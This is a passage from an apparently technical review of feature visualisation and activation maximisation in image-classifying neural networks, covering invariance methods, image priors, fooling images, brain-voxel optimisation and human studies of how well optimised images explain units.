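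Strictly speaking, neither direction is an invariance. Moving in any direction from the best input lowers the response, unless several eigenvalues tie for the largest. Exact invariances are common everywhere else. At (0.87, 0, 0.5), for example, h is about 4, and it keeps that value along the great circle to (0, 1, 0). For inputs of 50 numbers, an ordinary point lies on a 48-dimensional surface of equal responses. Berkes and Wiskott concluded that if a small rotation of an ordinary image leaves a unit's response unchanged, so do a huge number of other changes to that image, most of them hard to interpret. They therefore looked for the directions in which the response falls least from the best input.

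They used 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images, each reduced to 50 numbers, taken from a window that slid, turned and zoomed across the images. The training method favoured quadratic functions whose output changed slowly over time. They then turned each unit's best input in a chosen direction until the response fell below 80% of its maximum or the angle reached 90 degrees. For one unit, turning the input in the direction that shifted the phase of the stripes still left 99.6% of the maximum response at 90 degrees, while turning it in the direction that changed their orientation took the response below 80% at 55 degrees. In other units they found directions that changed the position, size or curvature of the pattern.

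The method always produces a complete ranking of directions, even for a unit with no interesting invariances. Berkes and Wiskott therefore compared their units with random quadratic functions whose outputs had the same mean and variance on the training patches. In 28% of the directions, the second derivative was small enough to pass a threshold that about 5% would pass by chance. Phase shift passed this threshold in all 50 units they tested. The other 72% of directions were no more invariant than those of random functions, so a picture from far down the ranking may mean very little, even if it looks tidy.

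### The same method for other networks

Most units are not quadratic, but near its best input a smoothly varying unit behaves much like one. Le, Ngiam and colleagues (2010), in *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this to extend the method to networks in general. They replaced the matrix H with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the activation with respect to every pair of pixels. A companion page, *Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, gives the procedure:

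1. Find the best input x⁺ among images of magnitude 1.
2. Compute the Hessian H at x⁺.
3. Restrict it to directions along the sphere by computing H̃ = BᵀHB, where the columns of B are perpendicular directions at right angles to x⁺.
4. Find the eigenvectors of H̃. The one with the largest eigenvalue gives the most invariant direction, and the one with the smallest gives the least invariant.
5. Turn x⁺ towards a chosen eigenvector w, through the images cos t · x⁺ + sin t · w, and make a video of the result. Stop when the activation drops below 70% of its maximum.

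For the three-pixel unit, step 3 removes the x₁ direction and leaves a matrix with eigenvalues 8 and 2, so the method again ranks x₂ above x₃.

Le and colleagues tried this on a tiled convolutional network, a variant in which neighbouring units may have different filters and the filters repeat every few steps. They trained it on greyscale versions of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. One unit, which received a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, had a Gabor filter as its best input. Along its five most invariant directions, the pattern moved, rotated or changed in scale. The activation changed most along the direction that rotated the pattern's edges opposite ways, which suggested that the unit was sensitive to whether the edges were parallel.

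They also examined units with random weights, some of which had grating-like best inputs. The best input alone could therefore make an untrained unit look as though it had learned something. However, their invariant directions were often messy and did not correspond to any one kind of change.

Le and colleagues judged this difference by eye. *Diverse feature visualizations* later measured it in VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with its search for a varied batch of images, which pushes the two most similar images as far apart as possible. In one trained layer of 256 units, allowing a 10% loss of activation increased this smallest distance at least twofold, and in some units a hundredfold. Units in a network of the same design with random weights were substantially less invariant. This is good evidence that training produces much of the invariance, although it does not test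 the Hessian method.

### Where the quadratic approximation breaks down

Erhan, Courville and Bengio addressed the subject in a 2010 report, *Understanding representations learned in deep architectures*. In a talk he gave as a doctoral student, *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, Erhan described new tools for visualising the "invariance manifold" of units in the upper layers. This manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved and with many dimensions, made up of images that leave a unit's activation nearly the same. It can therefore include changes that do not follow any single direction from the best input. Erhan called the manifolds interpretable and used them to compare ways of preparing a network before its main training. The work was still in progress and the comparisons were qualitative, so they could suggest differences between networks but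 not measure them.

Zeiler and Fergus credited the Hessian method with "some insight into invariances" but argued that the invariances of higher layers are too complex for a simple quadratic approximation to capture. They instead showed the nine strongest activations of a feature map over a set of real images.

Zeiler and Fergus did not test the objection, but geometry supports it. Every image on the path cos t · x⁺ + sin t · w is a blend of the same two images. That is enough for a phase shift, because a shifted sine wave is always a mixture of a sine and a cosine:

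sin(z + φ) = cos φ · sin z + sin φ · cos z

Striped patches therefore suit the method unusually well. It does not suit a dog turning its head, because blending two photographs cannot produce all the views in between. The image halfway along the path would look like a double exposure.

Max pooling and ReLU cause a different difficulty. For example, a unit that computes the larger of x₁ and 0.9x₂ from three pixels again has (1, 0, 0) as its best input. Close to that image the unit computes x₁, so every entry of the Hessian is zero, and the method gives the same result for the x₂ and x₃ directions. Further out, the activation towards x₂ falls to about 0.67 at 48 degrees and then climbs to 0.9 at 90 degrees, whereas towards x₃ it falls to 0. A video that stopped at 70% or 80% of the maximum would end before the two paths diverged. Apart from a step that normalises contrast, the hidden layers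 of Zeiler and Fergus's network consist of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, so the problem is serious for networks like theirs.

The objection is much weaker for the experiments described so far, because Berkes and Wiskott's units were exactly quadratic, and Le and colleagues' examples came from a one-layer network with small patches.

Later experiments confirm that inputs very different from the best one can still activate a unit strongly. One VGG-19 unit in *Diverse feature visualizations* responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the lines' position or orientation. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) studied 77 units in the final layer of ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, which had been trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. For each unit, they found an image that activated it strongly,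 then used an evolutionary search to look for images whose pixels differed as much as possible from that image's while the activation stayed close to its original level.

The average distance between the original and the new image was considerably larger than the median distance between two ImageNet photographs. Activation fell by 34% on average. The most extreme rotations, shifts and changes of scale that the researchers tried changed the pixels less but reduced activation more. A quadratic approximation around one image could not be expected to describe such a large region.

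A loss of 34% is still substantial, and an average image from this search would fall below Berkes and Wiskott's 80% cut-off. The changes were also mainly in brightness and contrast, and a fixed magnitude rules out some of these. When Tausani and colleagues instead maximised the difference in the network's later stages, the images varied in texture for middle layers and in pose for late layers. The invariances a search finds therefore depend on how it measures the difference between two images.

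### Testing a known transformation

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, took a more direct route. They chose a transformation, such as rotation, and measured how well each unit withstood it. First they set a threshold for each unit so that about 1% of random inputs exceeded it, and they described a unit above its threshold as firing. They then took inputs that activated the unit almost maximally, transformed them, and counted how often the unit still fired. The invariance score is

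S = L / G

where L is the firing rate on the transformed inputs and G is the rate on random ones. With G at 1%, a score of 20 means that the unit fired for 20% of the transformed inputs. Dividing by G prevents a unit that fires at everything from getting a high score.

Some tests used computer-generated gratings with varying phase or orientation. Others used natural video at 60 frames per second, comparing an image patch with the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. A convolutional Deep Belief Net with two layers gave these scores:

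| Test | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Grating, phase | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Grating, orientation | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, sideways movement | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The largest relative gain, about 80%, was for rotation in depth, the most complex of these transformations. Some of the improvement may simply be due to larger patches. Second-layer units received patches 31 pixels wide, compared with 11 in the first layer, so the same movement displaced a smaller fraction of their input.

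In stacked auto-encoders, which have no built-in pooling, depth helped much less. Goodfellow and colleagues retrained the best network of each depth 100 times and found a small but highly statistically significant improvement in invariance from one layer to three. The deeper networks lost a little invariance to sideways movement but gained more invariance to rotation. Penalties that kept activations rare and weights small had a larger effect than depth.

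Zeiler and Fergus applied a similar idea to whole layers of their ImageNet network by shifting, rotating and rescaling five photographs. Small changes strongly affected the activations in the first layer but had less effect near the top. The network's output was stable under shifting and rescaling but generally not under rotation.

These tests work at any depth and need no quadratic approximation, but *Diverse feature visualizations* points out that the researcher has to know the transformation in advance. A researcher who tested only movement, rotation and scale would have missed the change that most affected Le and colleagues' unit, which was the rotation of its edges in opposite directions.

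## Optimised images for networks trained on photographs

Activation maximisation had worked on image patches 12 pixels wide but failed on patches 20 pixels wide. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used colour images of 200 by 200 pixels. They trained a nine-layer auto-encoder, without labels, on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion adjustable weights, about a hundred times as many as other large networks of the time, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

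The network was trained without labels, so nobody could know in advance which unit responded to what. Le and colleagues therefore tested every unit on 37,000 labelled images, 13,026 of them faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, treating an activation above the threshold as detecting a face. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, the best unit in the untrained network scored 67%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters cut from the training images scored 74%. When the researchers removed images with faces from the training set, the best unit scored only 72.5%, so the original unit had evidently learned from the faces in the videos. The best units for cat faces and human bodies scored about 75% and 77%.

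Le and colleagues then searched for the image of magnitude 1 that activated the face unit most, and the result looked like a face. The 48 test images that activated the unit most also looked like faces. The unit's accuracy was 81.7%, so it misclassified almost 6,800 of the test images, but neither the optimised image nor the top 48 test images show how reliable it was.

### Class images

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to a convolutional network that they had trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Its last layer has one unit for each of 1,000 classes, so they knew which unit to maximise. They looked for the image I that maximises

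S_c(I) − λ||I||²

where S_c is the score of class c and λ is a constant that sets how heavily a large magnitude counts against the image. The procedure is short:

1. Start from the zero image, in which every pixel value is 0.
2. Compute the gradient of S_c with respect to the pixels by back-propagation, and subtract 2λI, the gradient of the penalty.
3. Move the image a small step in the resulting direction, and repeat until the objective stops rising.
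4. Add the mean training image.

The network was trained on photographs with the mean image subtracted, so the all-zero starting image represents the average photograph, and adding the mean at the end restores ordinary pixel values.

The penalty replaces Erhan and colleagues' fixed magnitude. If the score is a plain weighted sum w · I, the objective is highest at I = w/(2λ). For the two-pixel unit with weights (3, 4), setting λ = 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the same image as before. A smaller λ gives a brighter image with the same pattern, though in a deep network the pattern can change too.

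The score S_c is the value before the softmax, the final step that turns all the scores into probabilities:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Maximising P_c may sound more natural, but there are two ways to raise it. Suppose a network has three classes and gives an image scores of 5 for fox, 4 for dog and 4 for cat. The probability of fox is 58%. If the dog and cat scores fall to 0, it rises to 98.7%, although the image has become no more fox-like by the network's own score. With scores of 2, −5 and −5 it is 99.8%, even though the fox score has fallen. The gradient has the same two parts:

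∇ log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k

The second part pushes the image away from whichever other classes currently have a high probability. Simonyan and colleagues wanted a picture of one class, so they maximised the raw score S_c. They also tried the probability P_c and found the results less visually striking. Zhu and Cangelosi still chose the raw score in 2025 for the same reason.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) reported in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that the class images contained recognisable fragments, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. Unlike in a photograph of a fox, the fragments often appeared many times in one image.

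### Noise that a network classifies with confidence

Nguyen and colleagues used almost the same procedure for a different purpose. They maximised the softmax probability of a target class in a network similar to Krizhevsky's, starting from the mean ImageNet image plus a little noise, until it reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty made them easier to recognise but slightly lowered the probability.

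Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already found that a very small change to an image could make a network misclassify it. Given a photograph x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network assign x + r to l, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every image they tried in every network they studied, and people could hardly see the difference. One of the networks was Le and colleagues' auto-encoder, whose optimised image had looked like a face. A car classifier built on its top layer no longer recognised cars after the change.

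Random noise causes far fewer errors than optimised changes do. One digit-recognition network with two hidden layers misclassified every training image after optimised changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Random noise five times as large caused errors on only 5% of images.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, the number in a typical ImageNet input, and all the weights have the same size but mixed signs. Gradient ascent moves every value a tiny amount in the direction that raises the score, so the score gains 150,528 small contributions. If the values move by the same amount in random directions, most contributions cancel, and the net change is typically equal to only about 388 of them (√150,528). Real networks are not weighted sums, but Nguyen and colleagues cite work that attributes the effect to the networks' nearly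 linear behaviour over short distances, combined with the huge number of pixels.

That explains why a small change can have a large effect, but not why images that look like nothing at all can fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that training on labels teaches a network only to separate the classes, so it learns the probability of a class given an image but not the probability of the image itself. The region of image space that it assigns to "fox" may be far larger than the region that photographs of foxes occupy, so an image can be deep inside the "fox" region and still be far from any photograph of a fox. An ImageNet classifier also has no class for "none of these".

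The researchers used an evolutionary search to produce regular patterns that the network classified with high confidence, then trained a new network with these patterns as an extra class. For ImageNet, the median confidence that a new search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference.

Some of these patterns did contain clues to the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Many patterns repeated one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often dropped a little. So the fox ears in a class image probably repeat because the network responds more strongly to extra ears, and not just because of a defect in the search.

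### What each remedy assumes about photographs

To get recognisable pictures, researchers added assumptions about what photographs look like. Such an assumption is called a prior, and the penalty or step that enforces it is a regulariser. Mahendran and Vedaldi put the general form in one line. Leaving out a normalising constant, activation maximisation becomes a search for the image x that minimises

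R(x) − C · h(x)

where R(x) is large for images that do not look natural, h(x) is the unit's activation, and C sets how much the activation counts. They had introduced the idea of a natural image prior in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), for reconstructing a photograph from a network's activations. They argued that a network's behaviour away from natural images is of comparatively little interest, because people use networks on natural images.

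In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues altered the image after each gradient step with operations such as decay and blur. Decay multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, written 1 − θ in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). This is equivalent to Simonyan and colleagues' penalty, since a step of size η down the gradient of λ||I||² multiplies the image by 1 − 2ηλ. Decay relies only on extreme pixel values being rare. Shuffling a photograph's pixels into static leaves its magnitude unchanged, so decay does not favour the photograph over the static. Blur relies on a stronger assumption, that neighbouring pixels have similar values. Yosinski and colleagues also set pixels to zero if their values were small or they contributed little to the activation, on the assumption that much of the picture can stay empty.

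**Total variation.** Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, raised to a power β and summed over the image, on the assumption that photographs consist mostly of smooth patches. If brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row of pixels, the penalty with β = 1 is 1 whether the rise is a single jump or four steps of 0.25. Reconstructions made with this setting contained isolated spikes. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.25 for the four steps. This setting removed the spikes but made the images blurrier.

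**Random transformations.** Mahendran and Vedaldi also shifted the image by a random amount at every step, as engineers at Google had done before them. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops activating the unit after a shift, whereas a frog's eye remains recognisable. In their images for a "tree frog" unit, the shifts produced larger and crisper structures. The method assumes that the important content of a photograph survives small movements, so if a unit depends on exact position, the resulting picture will not show it.

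*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, reduced repetition by restricting part of the search to the centre of the image. Images of milk cans, for example, then contained far fewer duplicated fragments. The method assumes that a photograph has one main object near the middle, as many ImageNet photographs do.

**A learned generator.** All of these priors are hand-written rules. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) had instead trained a second network to reconstruct images from activations, so that it learned from examples what images look like. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a learned prior in activation maximisation. Their generator G is a network that turns a list of numbers z, called a code, into an image. The method searches for the code that maximises h(G(z)) by back-propagating from the pixels through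 the generator to the code. The result can only be an image that the generator can make, so the method assumes that the generator can produce whatever the unit responds to.

**Fourier parameters.** A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) searched over these waves while applying random transformations to the image. In the version Zhu and Cangelosi give, each of 1,000 steps turns the waves into an image, randomly shifts, scales or rotates it, and adjusts the waves along the gradient of the activation.

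When an image is optimised in Fourier form, the suppression of fine noise depends on how the waves that make up the image are scaled. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form itself, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because apart from a constant factor a Fourier transform only rotates the space of images, so a plain gradient step leads to the same image in either description. Photographs contain much stronger coarse waves than fine ones. If the search multiplies each wave by its typical strength s, the gradient for that wave is multiplied by s, and the resulting change in the image by s². A fine wave with a tenth of the strength of a coarse one can still grow, but a hundred times more slowly.

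**Fixed Fourier magnitudes.** In MACO, Fel and colleagues (2023) set every wave's magnitude to that of a typical photograph and searched only over the phases, so fine noise could not grow. Erhan and colleagues' 2009 condition, ||x|| = ρ, is looser. It fixes only the sum of the squared wave magnitudes, which is proportional to ||x||², while MACO fixes every term. MACO assumes that photographs differ mainly in phase. This suits photographs of whole scenes better than it suits a unit that detects a blank wall or a single set of fine stripes, because that unit's best input has a very different mix of waves.

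### The price of a clearer picture

A very large C produces noise that comes entirely from the network. If C is zero, the search returns whatever image the prior favours, regardless of the unit. Values in between give useful pictures, but a viewer can't tell from a finished picture which parts come from the network and which from the prior.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) argues that if a learned generator can draw only complete birds, the picture for a unit that responds only to beaks may still show a complete bird. Simpler priors are less likely to add content, but they can remove it. For example, extra copies of an object can raise a network's confidence, and a method that allows only one centred object produces a more natural picture but hides this effect. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues that choosing a regulariser is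 already an interpretation, made before anyone looks at the picture.

Another option is to change the network. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) shows class images from a ResNet trained to resist small misleading changes, and the images resemble animals. Their clarity is partly due to the network, but they reflect that network rather than an ordinarily trained one.

VITAL has an especially strong prior. It searches for an image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of a set of real images, rather than for one that maximises a unit's activation. For a class unit, the real images are random photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are patches that activate it strongly. Such patches often share a background, so VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated effect on the unit. This is meant to keep background features, such as grass, out of a picture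 of a beak.

Görgün and colleagues tested whether a network assigns a class image to the intended class. They also gave the images to CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text:

| Method | ResNet-50 agrees | CLIP agrees (ResNet-50 images) | ViT-L-32 agrees | CLIP agrees (ViT-L-32 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier parameters | 21% | 7% | 17% | 10% |
| Fixed magnitudes | 29% | 13% | 25% | 18% |
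| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 90% | 56% |
| Real photographs | – | 69% | – | 66% |

The first two methods maximise the score of the intended class, but the networks usually assigned the images to another class. Maximising a raw score does not limit the other scores, so one of them can end up higher, which is the reverse of the softmax problem. Görgün and colleagues attribute the errors to irrelevant features in the images.

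VITAL's scores are much higher, but they are also easier to achieve, because an image built to produce the same activations as photographs of foxes ought to be classified as a fox. The scores show that VITAL's images are recognisable, but not how much of each image would have come from the network without the photographs.

### Transformers and sparse features

Most of these priors were developed on convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts an image into square patches and, in each layer, mixes information between all of them. Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same Fourier search to three convolutional networks and a transformer with about 86 million weights. To visualise a hidden dimension of the transformer, they combined its activations across all patches. In the transformer, early layers gave dots, lines and stripes, and the patterns were more complex by the fifth layer. Zhu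 and Cangelosi compared the four networks' images by eye. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The transformer's images were more diffuse, with no clear outlines, while the smallest convolutional network tended to produce clusters of ladybugs.

A single unit may also be the wrong thing to visualise. Szegedy and colleagues compared the top-activating images of single units with those of random combinations of units and found equally clear themes in both. Researchers now often look for better combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Each feature corresponds to a combination of units, and activation maximisation can target it as if it were a unit.

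Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, compared images optimised for ordinary units with images optimised for sparse features. For each of 1,000 ImageNet test images, they found the six units or features that contributed most to the network's answer, used MACO to make an image that maximised the sum of their activations, and checked whether the network gave both images the same answer. For a standard vision transformer, the answers matched 11% of the time with ordinary units and 99% with sparse features. For ResNet-50, sparse features lowered the match rate from 92% to 83%.

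The gain for transformers is too large to be due to chance, and it fits the view that transformers spread information over many units. The gain also shows that the optimised images contain enough to trigger the answer, though a person may not see what the trigger is. Yamauchi and colleagues then match the images with short descriptions, such as "whisker spots" for a cat.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, checked features by editing the weights of the network's last layer. One feature in a ResNet-18 responded to golf balls, and its optimised image developed from noise through circular shapes into objects with a golf ball's texture. The unedited network classified a photograph of both a church and a golf ball as "church". Strengthening the golf ball feature changed the answer to "golf ball", and so did suppressing the church feature. This is better evidence than the optimised image alone that the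 feature affects the answer as its name suggests.

Researchers also examine directions trained to detect a named concept, such as "horse", from a layer's activations. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found that such detectors averaged 81% accuracy over 148 concepts, but those trained without a single example of the concept still reached 74%. Much of the accuracy therefore came from things that often appear alongside the concept. Accuracy alone could not reveal this, and they used feature visualisation to examine what the detectors had learned.

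### Images for the human visual cortex

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied activation maximisation to the brain. Back-propagation through a brain is impossible, so they first built a model of one. They started with brain scans of people watching film clips and ran the same clips through Inception V3, a network trained on ImageNet. They reduced the network's activations to about 78,000 numbers per frame and fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue in the scan. The weighted sums act as an extra layer on top of the network, and the units in this layer can be maximised like any others. They optimised each image for 2,500 steps, using Fourier parameters and random transformations.

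The images agreed with what neuroscientists already knew. Images optimised for voxels in V2, an early visual area, had patches of high contrast in the part of the visual field that those voxels respond to. Images for face-selective areas had eyes and mouths, and images for scene-selective areas had buildings and streets.

Shinkle and Lescroart then made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more strongly to the images made for them than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in only one, a face-selective area, for the other. They also made images from the average predicted response of four people and showed them to four different people. Three of the five regions responded significantly more to the images made for them.

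These results come from only a few people, but they are a stricter check than feeding an image back into the network that produced it. No brain responses were measured during the search, so an image that exploited a quirk of Inception V3 would not be expected to excite the intended region. The experiment compared the images only with those made for other regions, so it does not show whether an optimised face excites a face-selective area more than an ordinary photograph of a face does.

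## Tests of whether optimised images explain a unit

An optimised image can be clear and still be little help in predicting what its unit will respond to. To measure how much it helps, researchers show people the image and ask them to make predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on interpreting networks, defines an explanation's usefulness as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

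where P stands for probability. If people are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, its usefulness is 15 percentage points.

### Choosing between two photographs

The first test of this kind for hidden units came eleven years after Erhan and colleagues' report. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared optimised images with top-activating images, which they had included only as a simple baseline. Each trial went as follows:

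1. The researchers picked a feature map in Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They scored every image by averaging the feature map's activations over all positions.
2. A participant saw nine reference images with very high scores on one side of the screen and nine with very low scores on the other. In some trials these were optimised images, made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, and in others they were photographs.
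3. Two new photographs, the query images, appeared in the middle. One had a very high score and the other a very low one, and the participant had to choose the high one.
4. The screen showed the correct answer.

Participants who guessed would be right half the time. The first experiment tested ten people who knew convolutional networks on 45 feature maps. The second tested 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, on 80 feature maps, and also included trials with a single, strongly activating reference image.

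| Reference images | First experiment, nine high and nine low | Second experiment, nine high and nine low | Second experiment, one high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 82 ± 4% | 72 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |
| Photographs | 92 ± 2% | 91 ± 3% | 73 ± 4% |

The ranges extend two standard errors in each direction. Without reference images, participants in the first experiment scored close to chance, so the optimised images raised accuracy by roughly 30 points and the photographs by roughly 40. Participants were also more confident with photographs than with optimised images, and reached correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner on average.

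Borowski and colleagues tested whether the clear pictures in publications are typical of a network's units, a concern raised by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte. Participants did slightly better on feature maps picked for their clarity than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. With only nine hand-picked feature maps and ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Experts did no better than laypeople.

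One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the query images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That justifies the choice of query images but doesn't remove the advantage. If a feature map responds to grass and its top-activating images all show dogs on grass, a participant can correctly pick another photograph of a dog on grass while believing that the feature map detects dogs. The 92% therefore shows that people can match photographs, but not necessarily that they know what the feature map responds to.

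The optimised images also produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the search early to match the photographs' activations, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Image priors may also have made the optimised images less informative, since *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed priors can introduce biases from outside the network.

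### Less extreme photographs

Borowski and colleagues made the task easy because they wanted an upper limit on how much the images could help. With nine reference images on each side, the high query image always came from the top 110 of 50,000 photographs and the low one from the bottom 20. The scores don't cover the photographs in between, which make up nearly all of the 50,000.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made the task harder for two networks by using less extreme query images. In the least extreme version, they took the high query image from the 99th percentile, so one photograph in a hundred activated the unit even more strongly. Accuracy fell close to chance with optimised images and also dropped sharply with photographs, so neither kind of reference image helped people understand a unit's ordinary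 behaviour well.

This comparison would be unfair if a unit's strongest activations came from a separate kind of image, because the reference images would then be irrelevant to the harder questions. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the units' activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. That is some reassurance, but a unit can respond equally strongly to images of cats and cars, so a smooth distribution does not prove that all the images have something in common.

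Testing an explanation across a unit's whole range of activations is expensive, because most randomly chosen photographs barely activate the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a cheaper method that selects the most informative inputs for crowd workers to rate and combines several people's ratings using Bayes' rule. The method reduced the estimated cost of one large study from $108,000 to $720.

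Even the easy version may exaggerate how well people understand a unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task with photographs but replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which should carry almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

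Colin and colleagues attribute this to elimination. If the weakly activating reference images show corn and one query image also shows corn, a participant can choose the other query image without knowing what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues' participants could have eliminated images in this way in the trials with nine images on each side, but not in those with only a single strongly activating reference image, so elimination cannot explain the scores of 65% and 73%.

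### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of optimised images had good reason to expect them to explain a unit better than photographs do. Olah and colleagues argued in 2017 that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely occur alongside them. A photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur and often grass, whereas an optimised image should contain only what raises the unit's activation.

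Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether optimised images explain a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of Inception V1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

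Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. They were right 60 ± 3% of the time with no reference images, 68 ± 4% with nine optimised images, and between 66% and 67% with photographs or other combinations and versions of the images. The optimised images therefore improved accuracy by about 8 points, but they were not significantly better than photographs. This is evidence against the claim that optimised images are better at isolating causes, although it also shows that photographs lose their large advantage when participants can't simply match one scene with another.

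Participants could have achieved much of the 68% score without knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible would have scored about 63%, and so would always choosing the copy in which the square covered the more uniform area. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

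The task's fixed-size square is imprecise and may cover several features at once or only part of one. The effects of the two squares also differed much more in some trials than in others, and accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was larger. A more difficult task makes the benefit of a good explanation harder to detect, so more precise changes to the photographs might reveal an advantage that this experiment missed.

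### Larger and newer networks

Inception V1 dates from 2014, and its units might have been unusually hard or easy to understand. Larger networks have more units, so fewer of them might have to respond to several unrelated things. In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested these possibilities on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. They collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units, using the original task with extreme query images.

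None of the networks was easier to understand than Inception V1. With photographs as reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and slightly less often for the newest designs. Optimised images helped less than photographs for every network on which the researchers tried them, and accuracy with them tended to be lower for networks that classified ImageNet better. The researchers did not test optimised images for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method for making them.

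Optimised images were significantly more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small misleading changes to its input than for an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the clearer class images that networks trained this way produce. Photographs were still far more useful than optimised images for the resistant network.

A control experiment by Colin and colleagues, in which people saw uninformative reference images, complicates comparisons between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet-50 easier to understand than a vision transformer, with scores of 83% and 80%. Subtracting the control scores reverses the order, leaving a gain of about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer. The control does not overturn the finding that photographs beat optimised images, because that comparison was made within the same network.

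Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with a clicking task. They showed participants an optimised image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where the feature occurred in them. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. Scores run from 0 to 100, and chance is 50. An ordinary transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 86, whereas four newer, more general-purpose transformers of similar size scored between 71 and about 80.

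Participants saw all three kinds of help at once, so this experiment cannot show how much the optimised images contributed. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to clicking scores. When they described features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, although it had the lowest clicking score of the six networks.

Newer optimised images may do better than Olah and colleagues' version. In a study with 58 people, Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL, the method that matches the activations of real images, with other methods of optimising images. Participants rated how well an image fitted a class name, or how well an image for a hidden unit matched photograph patches that activated it. They also described class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The patches task favours VITAL, because it uses such patches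 to build its images, but participants had no patches or class names to guide their own descriptions, and those they gave for VITAL's images were considerably closer to the true class names. VITAL's images are evidently easier to recognise, but these tasks did not test whether they help people predict a unit's activations better than the patches alone.

### How the network processes an optimised image

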